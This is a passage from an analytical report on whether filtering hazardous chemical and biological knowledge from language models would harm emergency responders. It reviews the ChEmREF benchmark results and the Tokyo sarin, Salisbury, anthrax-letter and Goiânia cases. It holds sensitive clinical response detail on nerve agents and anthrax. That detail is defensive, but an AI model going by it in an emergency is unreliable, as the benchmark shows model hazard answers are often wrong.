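The crew might once have used WISER (Wireless Information System for Emergency Responders), a website and app that the US National Library of Medicine retired on 28 February 2023. NLM Technical Bulletin's *WISER to be Discontinued* (2023) describes the decision as part of a consolidation of the library's health information. It refers users to five tools with similar functions: the guidebook, CAMEO Chemicals, CHEMM, a radiation counterpart called REMM, and an app called Chemical Companion. CHEMM's *Alternative Resources* has a similar list but leaves out Chemical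 Companion. Most of the information is still available, but a firefighter who knew one app now has to know which of several tools to open.

Existing copies of WISER still work, but the library no longer updates their data. A firefighter who opens one today sees information older than the 2024 guidebook and may not realise it.

For chlorine, using an old guidebook would do limited harm. The Chlorine Institute's *CHLOREP Bulletin 2020 ERG Updates* (2020) gives the figures from two earlier editions. For a tank car in a light wind by day, the downwind distance was 6.2 miles in 2016 and 6.3 in 2020, and is 6.0 now. The distance for a small spill at night has changed more, from 1.1 kilometres in 2016 to 1.4 in 2020 and 1.5 in 2024, so a crew with the 2016 book would stop more than a quarter short of the current distance. That is still far better than having no book, though distances for other substances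 may have changed more. The U.S. Department of Transportation normally revises the guidebook every four years and advises users to check for corrections about every six months.

The NIOSH Pocket Guide depends on an agency that came close to losing most of its staff. The US health department announced mass layoffs on 1 April 2025, and they affected about 90% of NIOSH employees, according to *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* from the University of California, San Francisco. In June the health secretary proposed a budget that would have cut the agency's funding by 80%, according to *NIOSH Is Restored, Yet Uncertainty Clouds Agency’s Future* from LHSFNA, a construction workers' safety fund. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, named the Pocket Guide among essential programmes when it campaigned against the cuts.

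The government brought back about 300 people in May 2025 and revoked the layoff notices in mid-January 2026, which cleared the way for most employees to return. Congress then gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which AIHA's *Preserve NIOSH Campaign Talking Points* (2026) describes as full funding. But that fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, so the figure doesn't show how secure the agency is now.

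None of these accounts reports that the Pocket Guide went offline. But if the people who maintain a reference work leave, it stays available while its limits and advice go out of date, as WISER's data did. That is harder to notice than an outage. Defending hazard filtering because defenders have good public tools therefore relies on governments continuing to fund those tools.

Of the substitutes, a volunteer or small department is most likely to have the printed guidebook. The U.S. Department of Transportation aims to put a free copy in every publicly owned emergency vehicle, but it relies on other agencies to help distribute them voluntarily. Crews also need training to use the book, which a small department may find harder to arrange than a copy. Still, the book works without a battery, a telephone signal or a subscription. Access to the other substitutes depends more on a department's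 budget and its distance from the nearest hazmat team.

### How language models compare with the guidebook

In *ChEmREF*, Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025) of the University of Southern California tested whether language models could help crews with this work. They write that responders still rely largely on the printed guidebook and may spend a few minutes finding the right name or number. They built a benchmark around 1,035 hazardous materials from the guidebook's 2024 edition. Six models answered without access to the book, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and two models specialised in chemistry and medicine.

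The benchmark has three tasks, and the researchers scored the first in two parts:

| Task | What the model had to do | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Convert between formulas and other systematic codes | 97.2% | Phi-4 |
| Identification | Convert to or from a common name, for example from a UN number | 68.0% | GPT-4o |
| Response advice | Match the guidebook's recommendations | 52.7% | GPT-4o |
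| Examination | Answer 865 multiple-choice questions from hazmat quizzes | 63.9% | GPT-4o |

The models did best on chemical notation, which a fire crew rarely sees, and worse on the names and numbers that appear on tank cars. Most had trouble giving the UN number for a chemical's common name. A firefighter can find that number in the blue pages without knowing any chemistry.

For the advice task, the researchers drew 100 of the chemicals at random and asked about each under six headings, such as health and protective clothing. Another model graded each answer against the guidebook as 0, 0.5 or 1, so 52.7% could mean that many answers were about half right. GPT-4o's answer about a fire involving sodium superoxide scored 0.5. It contained several lists and covered breathing apparatus and communication with emergency personnel, but it omitted the risk that containers may explode when heated.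 The grading model was closely related to GPT-4o and might have favoured its answers. The researchers acknowledge this and report that a first responder's judgements agreed with the grader's.

The results on quantities are worse. When the guidebook's advice included a number, such as an evacuation distance, the models gave a number of the right kind only 20% of the time. For those answers Surana and colleagues measured the average relative error, where *y* is the guidebook's value and *ŷ* the model's:

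error = |*y* − *ŷ*| ÷ *y*

GPT-4o had the lowest average error, 2.0, which is equivalent to answering 990 feet when the correct distance is 330 feet. The chemistry model averaged 120, mostly because it greatly overestimated distances. This measure is a poor guide to safety, although the researchers treat it as a sign of caution. A model that always recommended a distance of zero would score exactly 1, better than every model they tested. Because an answer that is too low can never have an error above 1, a few huge overestimates can hide answers that would leave people inside the cloud.

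The models were also weak on the subjects a hazard filter targets. On average, the six models answered 46.5% of the questions on CBRN and chemical safety correctly, compared with 75.6% on hazard communication and workplace safety. The lower figure is rough because it comes from only three online quizzes.

These results suggest that filtering those models would have done the crew little harm, since the models' hazard knowledge was already unreliable. For a substance with a known number, the same would be true of a much better model. The advice task was graded against the guidebook, which the crew already has in the cab, so even a perfect model could only have matched it. The loss from filtering is then close to zero, and any crew that might have trusted GPT-4o's distances over the printed ones would probably have been better off with the filtered model.

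A developer could also use retrieval to give the guidebook back to a filtered model fairly easily. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, but a filter that removes whole documents might delete all 400 pages of the guidebook because one section covers criminal and terrorist use of chemical, biological and radiological agents. Retrieval should work better here than in the botulism case because 1017 is an exact search term. Surana and colleagues suggest giving models the full guidebook as a next step, but they did not test it.

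The benchmark doesn't measure how much filtering would hurt a crew that doesn't know what is leaking. Its identification and advice tasks start from a name, number or formula, so no model had to work from a greenish cloud and coughing residents. It also includes no models from 2026. The leading ones do so well on WMDP's biology questions that filtering would probably remove much more useful knowledge from them than from GPT-4o, but a biology test doesn't measure how well they would identify a gas. To find out, someone would have to give current models the clues that a first crew has and compare their answers with those of a specialist on the telephone. If the models did well, filtering would matter most to a small department that can't reach a specialist.

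## Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo, 1994–1995

On 20 March 1995, members of a religious sect called Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Thousands of people fell ill. Responders had no placard or shipping paper to identify the chemical, and nobody at the stations could name the cause. But doctors in Matsumoto, a city northwest of Tokyo, had treated victims of sarin nine months earlier, and one of those doctors recognised the symptoms on television.

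### Matsumoto, June 1994

The sect released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) reports that the sarin poisoned about 600 residents and rescue workers. Hospitals admitted 58 people, and seven died. *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005), a review, reports that the seven died outside hospital and that all the patients admitted to hospital recovered. The claim that they all recovered is doubtful, because the Los Angeles Times' *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims*, written a week after the Tokyo attack, mentions a Matsumoto woman who was still on life support.

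*Kōno Yoshiyuki*, a profile of the man who made the first emergency call, describes how the police wrongly made him their main suspect, although his wife had collapsed and he spent a month in hospital himself. While the police were looking for one local culprit, hospitals elsewhere probably had less reason to prepare for a second attack.

Morita and colleagues studied the symptoms and blood tests of 264 people who sought treatment. Their paper appeared in the *Lancet*, a medical journal, in July 1995, four months after the Tokyo attack and too late for the hospitals there to use.

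### How sarin poisons and how doctors treat it

Nerves send signals to muscles and glands by releasing the chemical acetylcholine. The enzyme acetylcholinesterase normally breaks it down almost at once, which ends the signal. Sarin disables the enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and the muscles and glands keep receiving the signal. Doctors call the resulting signs the cholinergic syndrome, which organophosphate pesticides can also cause.

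*Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) sorts the effects by where acetylcholine acts. At muscarinic receptors, found in glands and in the muscles of the airways and gut, it makes the airways tighten and fill with fluid and shrinks the pupils to pinpoints. At nicotinic receptors, which control voluntary muscles, it causes twitching and then weakness. In the brain, it can cause seizures, coma and loss of the drive to breathe.

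Yanagisawa (2006) reviewed the victims of both attacks and found that small pupils and heavy secretions were common even in mild cases, while twitching and weakness appeared in severe ones. A doctor could therefore see an important clue in patients who were still walking.

Staff remove contaminated clothing and wash the patient, support breathing, and give antidotes, all of which a team can do at the same time. Atropine blocks the muscarinic receptors, which dries and opens the airways, but it doesn't restore strength to weak muscles. Pralidoxime can free the enzyme from the poison if given early enough, and doctors use sedatives called benzodiazepines to stop seizures. Because these drugs treat the syndrome, doctors can start them before a laboratory has identified the agent.

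### The morning of 20 March

Most of the times below come from *The Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* (Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998). Tetsu Okumura was an emergency doctor at St. Luke's International Hospital, near one of the stations. Jiji Press' *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* gives the time of the fire department's message to the hospital. The first patient's arrival time is an estimate, worked back from *Recognize the Importance of Partner Communications*, an account of the attack's lessons by FEMA, the US emergency management agency.

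| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:00 | The sect releases sarin on three subway lines |
| 8:09 | The ambulance control centre receives its first call, about sick people at one station |
| 8:16 | The fire department tells St. Luke's that there has been an explosion |
| About 8:30 | The first patient reaches St. Luke's |
| By about 9:10 | Calls have come in separately from 15 stations |
| About 10:00 | The fire department names the chemical, wrongly, as acetonitrile |
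| About 11:00 | The police identify sarin |
| After 11:00 | Hospitals and the fire department learn this from television news |

At first the control centre did not realise that the calls had a single cause. The report of an explosion also misled the hospitals. Crisis Medicine's *Nerve Agent MCI*, a training firm's summary, describes how the first hospitals prepared for blast injuries, burns and carbon monoxide poisoning.

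The second error was easier for doctors to catch. The body slowly converts acetonitrile, a solvent, to cyanide, which doesn't normally cause pinpoint pupils, so the doctors didn't believe the report. In *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues count 641 patients at St. Luke's that day. The Los Angeles Times' early figure of 1,410 is probably wrong. Five patients arrived in cardiac or respiratory arrest, with very small pupils and very low levels of the enzyme's counterpart in their blood. Two died and three recovered.

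The police identified the poison with a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates a sample into its components and measures their fragments. They matched the result to sarin in a digital database from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They had the match after almost three hours, but did not pass it directly to the hospitals or the fire department. One university hospital waited six hours for confirmation, according to *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a systematic review.

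Most medical accounts give 12 deaths. Jiji Press now gives 14, with more than 6,000 people injured.

### The telephone call

Nobuo Yanagisawa, who had treated sarin patients at Shinshu University Hospital in Matsumoto, saw the crisis on television and called St. Luke's to explain the treatment. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff then quickly began giving atropine to hundreds of people. A hospital official told the newspaper that few of the younger doctors had heard of nerve gas. According to other accounts, a doctor from Shinshu phoned hospitals across the Tokyo region and faxed them information on sarin.

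It's hard to tell how much time the call saved. FEMA describes the doctor's expertise as "likely lifesaving", but also reports that St. Luke's began the appropriate antidote treatment only after the television news, about two and a half hours after its first patient arrived. Neither account gives the time of the call. Both could be partly right if the hospital gave some patients atropine early and waited for confirmation before giving the full combination of antidotes, but that is a guess.

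Nobody at St. Luke's had to ask for the call, which gave it an advantage over any reference work or model. Yanagisawa recognised what he saw and told people who might not have known what to ask. The Matsumoto cases also helped after the emergency, because doctors could tell patients to expect normal eyesight within a week to a month.

But this help depended on an experienced doctor happening to be watching television and getting through to a hospital in chaos. Japan had only two poison information centres. Okumura and colleagues argue that such centres should collect what is known about a poison and send it to hospitals, fire departments and the police. They could then get the same kind of help without relying on chance.

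### Staff who fell ill from treating patients

Nobody decontaminated the victims at the stations. Ambulance crews took 688 people to hospital, while more than 4,000 others walked, took taxis or got lifts there. Sarin evaporated from their clothes, and the people helping them breathed it in.

The fire department sent 1,364 emergency medical technicians, and 135 of them (9.9%) needed hospital treatment for symptoms. The technicians wore ordinary work clothes without masks, and most of the 135 fell ill on the way to hospital in vehicles with closed windows. An order to open the windows went out only after that. About forty minutes into the response, the police had ordered rescuers entering the subway to wear gas masks.

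In a later survey at St. Luke's, 23% of staff reported signs of exposure. The share was 39.3% among nursing assistants, who had close contact with patients, and 18.2% among clerks. It was 45.8% among staff in the chapel, which the hospital had filled with patients. *Secondary exposure of medical staff to sarin vapor in the emergency room* (1995) reports that 13 of the 15 doctors in a university hospital's emergency room noticed symptoms at the same time while trying to resuscitate two victims. Six of the staff there received atropine.

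These exposures happened partly because crews did not know that clothing gives off vapour. If they had known, they could have opened the windows an hour earlier. But crews and hospitals also lacked masks, protective suits and showers, which a warning could not have supplied.

### From signs to a suspected poison

A recognition aid can guide a doctor who has never seen a nerve agent casualty. Sardarian, Givens and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to Treating Patients Exposed to Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN)*, describe how a US military medical school teaches one called CRESS, which comes from NATO. The letters stand for consciousness, respirations, eyes, secretions and skin. The user checks each in turn and compares the combination with the typical pattern for each class of poison. In simplified form, three of the patterns are:

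| Sign | Nerve agent | Opioid overdose | Cyanide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Reduced, often with seizures | Reduced | Lost quickly, often with seizures |
| Respirations | Laboured, or stopped | Slow and shallow, or stopped | Fast or gasping, then stopped |
| Eyes | Pinpoint pupils | Pinpoint pupils | Normal or large pupils |
| Secretions | Heavy | Normal | Normal |
| Skin | Sweating | Normal or bluish | Pink or bluish |

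With this table, a doctor at St. Luke's could have checked patients' pupils to rule out acetonitrile, which has cyanide-like effects, and suspected a nerve agent from their secretions. The doctor could not have used CRESS to tell sarin from another nerve agent or a pesticide, but the first treatment is much the same. CRESS is less reliable when a patient shows only some of the signs or has taken several drugs.

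The Paris Fire Brigade trains its crews to act on a suspected class of poison before anyone confirms it. *The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) chain of survival* (Calamai, Derkenne and colleagues, 2019) describes the order of actions. Removing the outer layer of clothing comes first, so staff can protect themselves without knowing the poison. Crews then look for the same symptom in several patients, or for far more casualties than a small explosion would cause. The second sign would have fitted the Tokyo attack well. The brigade also warns that portable detectors are often imperfect and that some chemicals cause no early symptoms.

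There is less evidence that teaching CRESS improves diagnosis. Sardarian and colleagues surveyed 45 student teams, and 64% were quite or extremely satisfied with what they had learned, but the researchers did not compare the students' abilities before and after the course. They also cite a 2018 survey in which 39 of 164 US training programmes for emergency doctors had no toxicology placement. Some doctors may therefore receive a card with five headings but have little training in using it.

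### Moscow and Salisbury

In October 2002, armed militants held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped a sedating chemical into the building before they stormed it, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the chemical and the lack of prompt care. The authorities did not tell the doctors what they had used. Days later the health minister said it was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Doctors could have suspected an opioid from the patients' signs, and some reportedly did and gave naloxone, the standard antidote. But only a warning from the authorities beforehand would have allowed hospitals to prepare enough naloxone and rescuers to plan how to keep hundreds of airways open.

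Doctors in Salisbury, England, had the opposite difficulty. On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench after exposure to Novichok, a nerve agent. Medics first suspected an opioid overdose, NDTV reported. This was reasonable, because opioids and nerve agents both cause pinpoint pupils and overdoses are far more common than nerve agent poisonings.

Hospital staff later described several clues that changed their minds. The nursing director pointed to the arrival of a police officer with similar symptoms. The hospital's medical director told Rimmer (2019) that the patients did not respond to treatment as expected, and that staff then worked out that the poison was an organophosphate. Duncan Murray, who led intensive care, said that the signs began to make sense when police learned that Skripal was a former spy (WESA, 2018). A hazard filter wouldn't remove news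 reports about a spy, so a filtered model could have recognised his name as easily as an unfiltered one.

The Law Society of Ireland's *Blurry vision* (2020) reports a talk by the hospital's CBRN adviser, who said his main concern had been to protect staff and the public. Doctors again had help from people with rare experience. According to The Independent, Murray credited the Skripals' survival mainly to basic critical care, with help from experts who included scientists at Porton Down, a nearby government defence laboratory.

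Four months later, in nearby Amesbury, Novichok poisoned Dawn Sturgess and her partner, Charlie Rowley. According to her family's account in The Independent, paramedics suspected a nerve agent, but the police believed the couple had taken drugs, and the police view prevailed. At a public inquiry hearing, one speaker said heroin in Rowley's blood justified passing on the overdose theory, but accepted that "greater heed should have been paid to the views of the paramedics", the BBC reported. The paramedics were already right, so a second opinion from a model would have helped only if it had persuaded the police.

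### What a model could have changed

The four tests for a substitute give different results for the three main events:

| Test | Tokyo | Moscow | Salisbury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the knowledge exist? | Yes, in toxicology texts and among Matsumoto's doctors | Yes, doctors knew how to treat opioid overdose | Yes, in texts and at Porton Down |
| Can staff find it in time? | Some hospitals, through a telephone call | The class of drug, by inference from the signs | Yes, once they doubted the overdose theory |
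| Can they apply it? | Hospitals could treat, but lacked protection and decontamination | With difficulty, because so many people needed help at once | Yes, in intensive care |
| Are they allowed to have it? | Yes, but the police did not send it to them | No, the authorities kept the agent secret | Yes |

A general model would have been most useful to the puzzled doctors at St. Luke's. If they had described small pupils, heavy secretions and twitching in many patients at once, a model with good toxicology could have suggested the cholinergic syndrome in seconds. This would have brought the diagnosis forward by at most the two and a half hours before the television news, and by less if Yanagisawa called early. The doctors would have had to describe those signs, because even an excellent model might have given them advice about burns if they had asked how to prepare for victims of an underground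 explosion.

A filtered model might have done as well, because pesticides cause the same syndrome as sarin and call for similar first treatment. It could have learned the pattern from ordinary medical text without reading about sarin, though that depends on whether the filter keeps toxicology chapters that cover both poisons.

During the Tokyo attack, the radio link between ambulance crews and the control centre failed, and no AI model would have repaired it. Japanese law required specially trained technicians to get a doctor's permission for each advanced procedure, which they couldn't do without the link. They treated none of the victims with the airway devices they knew how to use. Okumura and colleagues think more patients might have survived if the law had let technicians secure an airway on their own authority, though they warn that the procedure is dangerous when performed by people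 who are unprepared.

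## The anthrax letters of 2001 and what a small health department can call on

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that people usually catch from infected animals or their hides, and it doesn't spread from person to person. The skin form is easy to treat, but the inhalational form, which develops when someone breathes in spores, often kills. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* reports 22 cases, half of them inhalational, and five deaths. The Tokyo hospitals lacked knowledge that doctors in Matsumoto already had, whereas in 2001 nobody had properly established one of the most important facts, that sealed envelopes could endanger the people who sorted them.

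### How Florida recognised the first case

Early on 2 October, a 63-year-old newspaper photo editor arrived at a Florida emergency room with fever, vomiting and confusion. The United States had not had a case of inhalational anthrax since 1976. His doctors suspected meningitis and took a sample of spinal fluid. *Index Case of Fatal Inhalational Anthrax Due to Bioterrorism* (Bush, Abrams and colleagues, 2001) describes the fluid as cloudy. A microscope showed many rod-shaped bacteria in it. The most common causes of bacterial meningitis in adults are round, so the rods were a strong clue that the cause was unusual. *Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax* (2001), which describes the first ten inhalational cases, reports that anthrax bacteria grew from the fluid within seven hours. The state laboratory confirmed the result on 4 October, and the patient died the next day.

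The county health department began its investigation about 36 hours before it had confirmation, according to GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. Florida officials then notified every hospital, tried to fax a letter to every licensed doctor in the state and set up a telephone line.

These warnings helped them find a second patient. A 73-year-old mailroom worker at the same company had been in another hospital since 1 October with what looked like pneumonia. His doctor reported the case on 4 October (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002, *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States*). He was already on antibiotics when staff took blood for culture, and nothing grew. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed other tests and did not confirm his case until 15 October.

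### Four postal workers in Washington

The letter to Senator Tom Daschle passed through the Brentwood sorting centre in Washington on 12 October, and a member of his staff opened it three days later. Four Brentwood workers fell ill on 16 October:

| Patient | First sought care | What the doctors did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 55 | 18 October, own doctor | Diagnosed a viral illness; no X-ray or antibiotics | Returned 21 October and died that day |
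| Man, 56 | 19 October, hospital | Saw a widened space between the lungs on X-ray; blood culture grew anthrax within 11 hours | Survived |
| Man, 56 | 20 October, hospital | Saw the same sign; blood culture grew anthrax within 15 hours | Survived |
| Man, 47 | 21 October, emergency department | Read the X-ray as normal, gave fluids and sent him home | Returned 22 October and died within six hours |

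Four patients are too few to prove that earlier suspicion would have saved the two who died, and the survivors also had a visible sign on their first X-rays.

The doctor who saw the first man on 18 October would probably have gained little by asking an expert. That day the head of the Postal Service, relying on public health advice, held a press conference at Brentwood, partly to assure staff that they were at low risk. A doctor who called the authorities would probably have heard the same thing.

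The last of the four sought care early on the morning of 21 October. A Virginia hospital had admitted one of his colleagues with suspected anthrax on the 19th and told the CDC, so a warning that named Brentwood could have reached every emergency department in the area by then. The published case report doesn't mention whether the doctors who sent him home had heard about the colleague or knew where their patient worked.

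On 24 October, a mail worker who sorted post for the State Department went to an emergency room with fever and chest pain. Like their colleagues a few days earlier, his doctors read his X-ray as normal and wrongly thought he had a virus. But these doctors also took blood cultures and prescribed ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that works against anthrax, probably because the Brentwood cases were by then national news. The cultures grew rod-shaped bacteria after 17 hours, and he survived.

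### What nobody had established about sealed envelopes

GAO explains why the CDC thought postal workers were safe. No postal worker had fallen ill in Florida or New York, where the first letters went. The recovered envelopes had been taped shut, so only the people who opened them seemed to be in danger. The scientific literature also suggested that too few spores would escape from a sealed envelope to cause inhalational anthrax. On 15 October New Jersey's state epidemiologist, its chief investigator of disease outbreaks, told workers at the sorting centre near Trenton that their chance of catching anthrax from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal".

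Some postal workers later argued that the dust in their machines should have made it clear to everyone that mail leaks. *Winds of war researchers track airborne anthrax*, a trade press article, reports that Canadian researchers had earlier noticed spores escaping from a sealed envelope. They never measured the leak and treated it as an anecdote, and the CDC was apparently unaware of their study.

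Testing did not correct the mistake in time. A local hazmat team ran two quick tests at Brentwood on 18 October, and both were negative. A contractor took samples for slower laboratory tests that evening, but these did not come back positive until the 22nd, a day after the Postal Service closed the sorting floor. The first suspected case also left room for doubt. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* notes that the man worked in a part of the building where the letter had not been, and also had a job at another mail facility. CDC officials reportedly told postal managers on 20 October that there was no reason to close Brentwood until they had confirmed inhalational anthrax in an employee.

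A CDC official later told Congress that the agency "did not know what we did not know". A language model trained on everything published before October 2001 would probably have given the same answer as the CDC, because it would have learned from the same literature, and it might have sounded just as sure. Filtering would therefore have lost almost nothing on this question, and a filtered model that said it had no information could even have done less harm.

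The Florida county avoided the mistake even though it knew no more about envelopes. On 12 October it offered antibiotics to the 32 postal workers most likely to have handled the company's mail, three days before tests confirmed spores at a post office. The department's director thought the only risk in acting early was criticism for wasting public money. GAO similarly concluded that agencies facing an uncertain and possibly fatal danger should choose the action least likely to hurt people. A general model could have suggested that rule even if its developer had removed text about anthrax from its training data.

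### Knowledge that existed but did not arrive

Other information was available in time, but the people who had it did not share it promptly. New Jersey's epidemiologist learned only a year later that Florida had given postal workers antibiotics on 12 October and had found preliminary signs of contamination the next day. He said that if his state had known, it would very likely have tested the Trenton centre at once. On 19 October an Army laboratory briefed the FBI about the powder in the Daschle letter, with nobody from the CDC or the Postal Service present. The FBI says it passed the details to the CDC's liaison officer on 22 October, but he remembers the date as the 24th. The director of Washington's health department first learned about the nature of the powder from a newspaper.

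GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003), which draws on interviews with officials in all six affected areas, found that agencies generally communicated well with each other but that health departments had difficulty reaching clinicians.

A model couldn't have closed these gaps. Its training data would have ended before the letters, and a search tool could have found only what the agencies had published. The knowledge that counted was about particular people and places, such as which sorting centre the letter had passed through. It also changes how a doctor should interpret ordinary symptoms, as some rough arithmetic shows. In about two weeks that autumn, Traeger and colleagues received 226 reports of illness from a postal workforce of 3,263 in Palm Beach County, and none was anthrax. At the same rate, Brentwood's 2,490 or so workers would have had about 172 ordinary illnesses alongside their four anthrax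 cases:

4 ÷ (4 + 172) ≈ 2.3%

Even a doctor who knew that Brentwood was contaminated would usually have been right to expect another illness in a sick employee. But a 2% chance of a disease that killed nearly half of its treated patients is a good reason to take blood cultures and start antibiotics. Without the news about Brentwood, the chance would have seemed negligible, and doctors would soon have ignored a model that suggested anthrax for every feverish patient.

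### What a small department can use today

In the United States, the local health department normally responds first, and state and federal agencies help when it asks. A small county's health officer who hears of a suspected anthrax case today needs to know little about the disease, because most of the job is contacting experts on it.

The first call goes to the state epidemiologist's office, which usually has someone on duty at night. The CDC also has a 24-hour line at its emergency operations centre, which it created after the 2001 attacks. The duty officer there can find an anthrax expert. If the officer suspects a deliberate release, the police and the FBI must know as well.

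For testing, the United States has the Laboratory Response Network. It already existed in 2001 and confirmed that year's cases. An ordinary hospital laboratory acts as a sentinel. It runs a few basic tests, and if it can't rule anthrax out, it stops and sends the sample to a reference laboratory, usually the state's own, which has the approved tests to confirm the result. The CDC and a few other national laboratories do more specialised work, such as comparing strains.

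The Health Alert Network carries warnings between the CDC, the states and local departments, which pass them on to hospitals and doctors. It also existed in 2001, although GAO lists it among the systems the CDC was still investing in. On 2 October 2001, the day the photo editor went into hospital, the CDC happened to issue a bioterrorism alert that included advice on anthrax.

The officer can read the CDC's treatment guidance online without an account. ASPR TRACIE, a service of the federal health department, has a library of emergency plans and a help desk. Its staff answer questions during office hours, so it is more useful for writing a plan in advance than for getting help on a Friday night.

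### One suspected case, from the first call to a result

Suppose a mailroom worker comes to a small rural hospital on a Friday evening with fever, drenching sweats, vomiting and shortness of breath. The hospital is three hours by road from the state laboratory. The blood culture times come from the 2001 cases, and the other times are estimates.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | The doctor takes blood cultures, starts antibiotics and orders an X-ray |
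| 19:00 | The X-ray shows a widened space between the lungs; the doctor suspects anthrax and calls the health department |
| 19:30–21:00 | The health officer reaches the state's on-call epidemiologist, who brings in the CDC; they agree on treatment and tests |
| From 21:00 | The officer asks the family and employer about the patient's work and travel, and whether anyone else is ill |
| Saturday, 05:00–18:00 | Bacteria grow in the blood culture; the hospital laboratory sees rods and calls the state laboratory |
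| Saturday, 11:00 to midnight | After a few basic tests, a driver delivers the sample |
| Saturday evening to Sunday morning | A genetic test gives a first result |
| Sunday or Monday | Slower tests confirm it |

The whole process takes two to three days, about as long as it took in Florida in 2001. Treatment and the search for other patients can't wait that long. It also matters that the doctor takes samples for culture before giving antibiotics, because the drugs can stop bacteria from growing in samples taken later, as they probably did with the Florida mailroom worker.

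If the doctor doesn't suspect anthrax on Friday, the next chance to detect it is the culture on Saturday, and everyone else exposed at the same workplace waits another 10 to 23 hours for a warning. If the doctor sends the patient home without taking a culture, the case may be missed entirely.

### Who answers the telephone

The schedule above depends on someone at the health department answering the phone at seven on a Friday evening. In some rural counties the health officer works part-time and the office has no night staff, so the call goes to an answering service or directly to the state.

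After two people from one workplace in Florida fell ill, health staff reviewed more than 500 hospital charts, took 1,076 nasal swabs and recommended antibiotics for 1,114 people. Elsewhere, officials sometimes had less than 24 hours to set up a clinic. Many of the departments GAO studied had no backup for their telephones and computers, and their staff generally lacked mobile phones and laptops. One had to turn away volunteer doctors and nurses because it couldn't check their credentials. Local and state officials said they could hardly have kept going if the outbreak had been larger.

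This evidence is more than twenty years old, and almost everyone now has a mobile phone. But most of it comes from large cities and their states, so a department with a handful of staff would probably have struggled more. A rural department also can't assume that it will never have a case. *Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax in an Elderly Woman, Connecticut, 2001* (Griffith, Mead and colleagues, 2003) describes a patient from a rural area. A team from the CDC and the Connecticut and New York state health departments found no spores in her home or community, but found them in four of 13 sorting machines at the regional postal centre.

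A small department therefore depends heavily on the CDC. Staff from NIOSH, the CDC's workplace safety institute, helped test the contaminated postal buildings in 2001. NIOSH nearly lost most of its staff in 2025, and the federal health department also cut other CDC staff that year. It is unclear whether a health officer who calls the duty line now waits longer for a specialist, or whether the CDC could still send investigators to several states at once.

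### Which steps a model could speed up

A general model could help most by prompting a doctor to suspect the disease. A doctor who describes the sweats, the vomiting and the X-ray to a capable model might see anthrax in a list of possible causes within seconds, and a question about the patient's job might move it up the list. A filtered model is at a disadvantage here because anthrax is among the first subjects a biological hazard filter would target. News reports about the letters might survive the filter and teach the model that anthrax was linked to mail, but the X-ray sign is more likely to appear in the medical text that the filter removes. Even a good model couldn't have caught the shadow that the Washington doctors first missed on the fourth man's X-ray if it had only their description.

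Filtering should matter less for interpreting guidance. The CDC's public advice on anthrax recommends different drugs if the patient may have meningitis. A model with that document in its prompt could point this out, and the open-book results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a filtered model might do so nearly as well as an unfiltered one. The specialist on the duty line can also point it out, and will ask about things the doctor left out.

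A model could draft an alert to local doctors in a minute or two, while a health officer might need an hour. The officer would still have to check the draft carefully, because the model could have learned errors from news reports. On 11 October 2001, for example, a Postal Service bulletin wrongly suggested that nasal swabs could diagnose anthrax, and news reports went on calling the swabs a test for the disease even after the Postal Service corrected the bulletin. The officer would also have to get the alert to the doctors, which health departments found difficult in 2001.

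The slowest steps in the schedule would take as long even with the best possible model. Bacteria need hours to grow, and a driver has to take the sample to the state laboratory. Someone with legal authority has to decide whether to close a building, and staff have to hand out the antibiotics. If the doctor already suspects anthrax on Friday evening, a model might save the department an hour or two of reading and writing before the result arrives on Sunday or Monday.

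## Radioactive sources not recognised: Goiânia 1987 and London 2006

Hospitals take blood cultures from most patients with a serious infection, so a culture can reveal anthrax even when no doctor has thought of it. No routine hospital test identifies radioactive material, so someone has to suspect radiation and find an instrument to measure it. The early signs give little reason to suspect radiation, because vomiting and diarrhoea have far more common causes.

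### Sixteen days in Goiânia

At the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, in central Brazil, moved to new premises. It left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137, a radioactive material that emits gamma rays, and did not tell the licensing authority. *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives a day-by-day account of what followed.

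Between 10 and 13 September 1987, two men looking for scrap removed the part containing the caesium from the derelict building. By the 13th both were vomiting, which they blamed on something they had eaten. One of them then developed diarrhoea, dizziness and a swollen hand. He sought medical help on 15 September, was told he had an allergic reaction to bad food, and stayed at home for a week.

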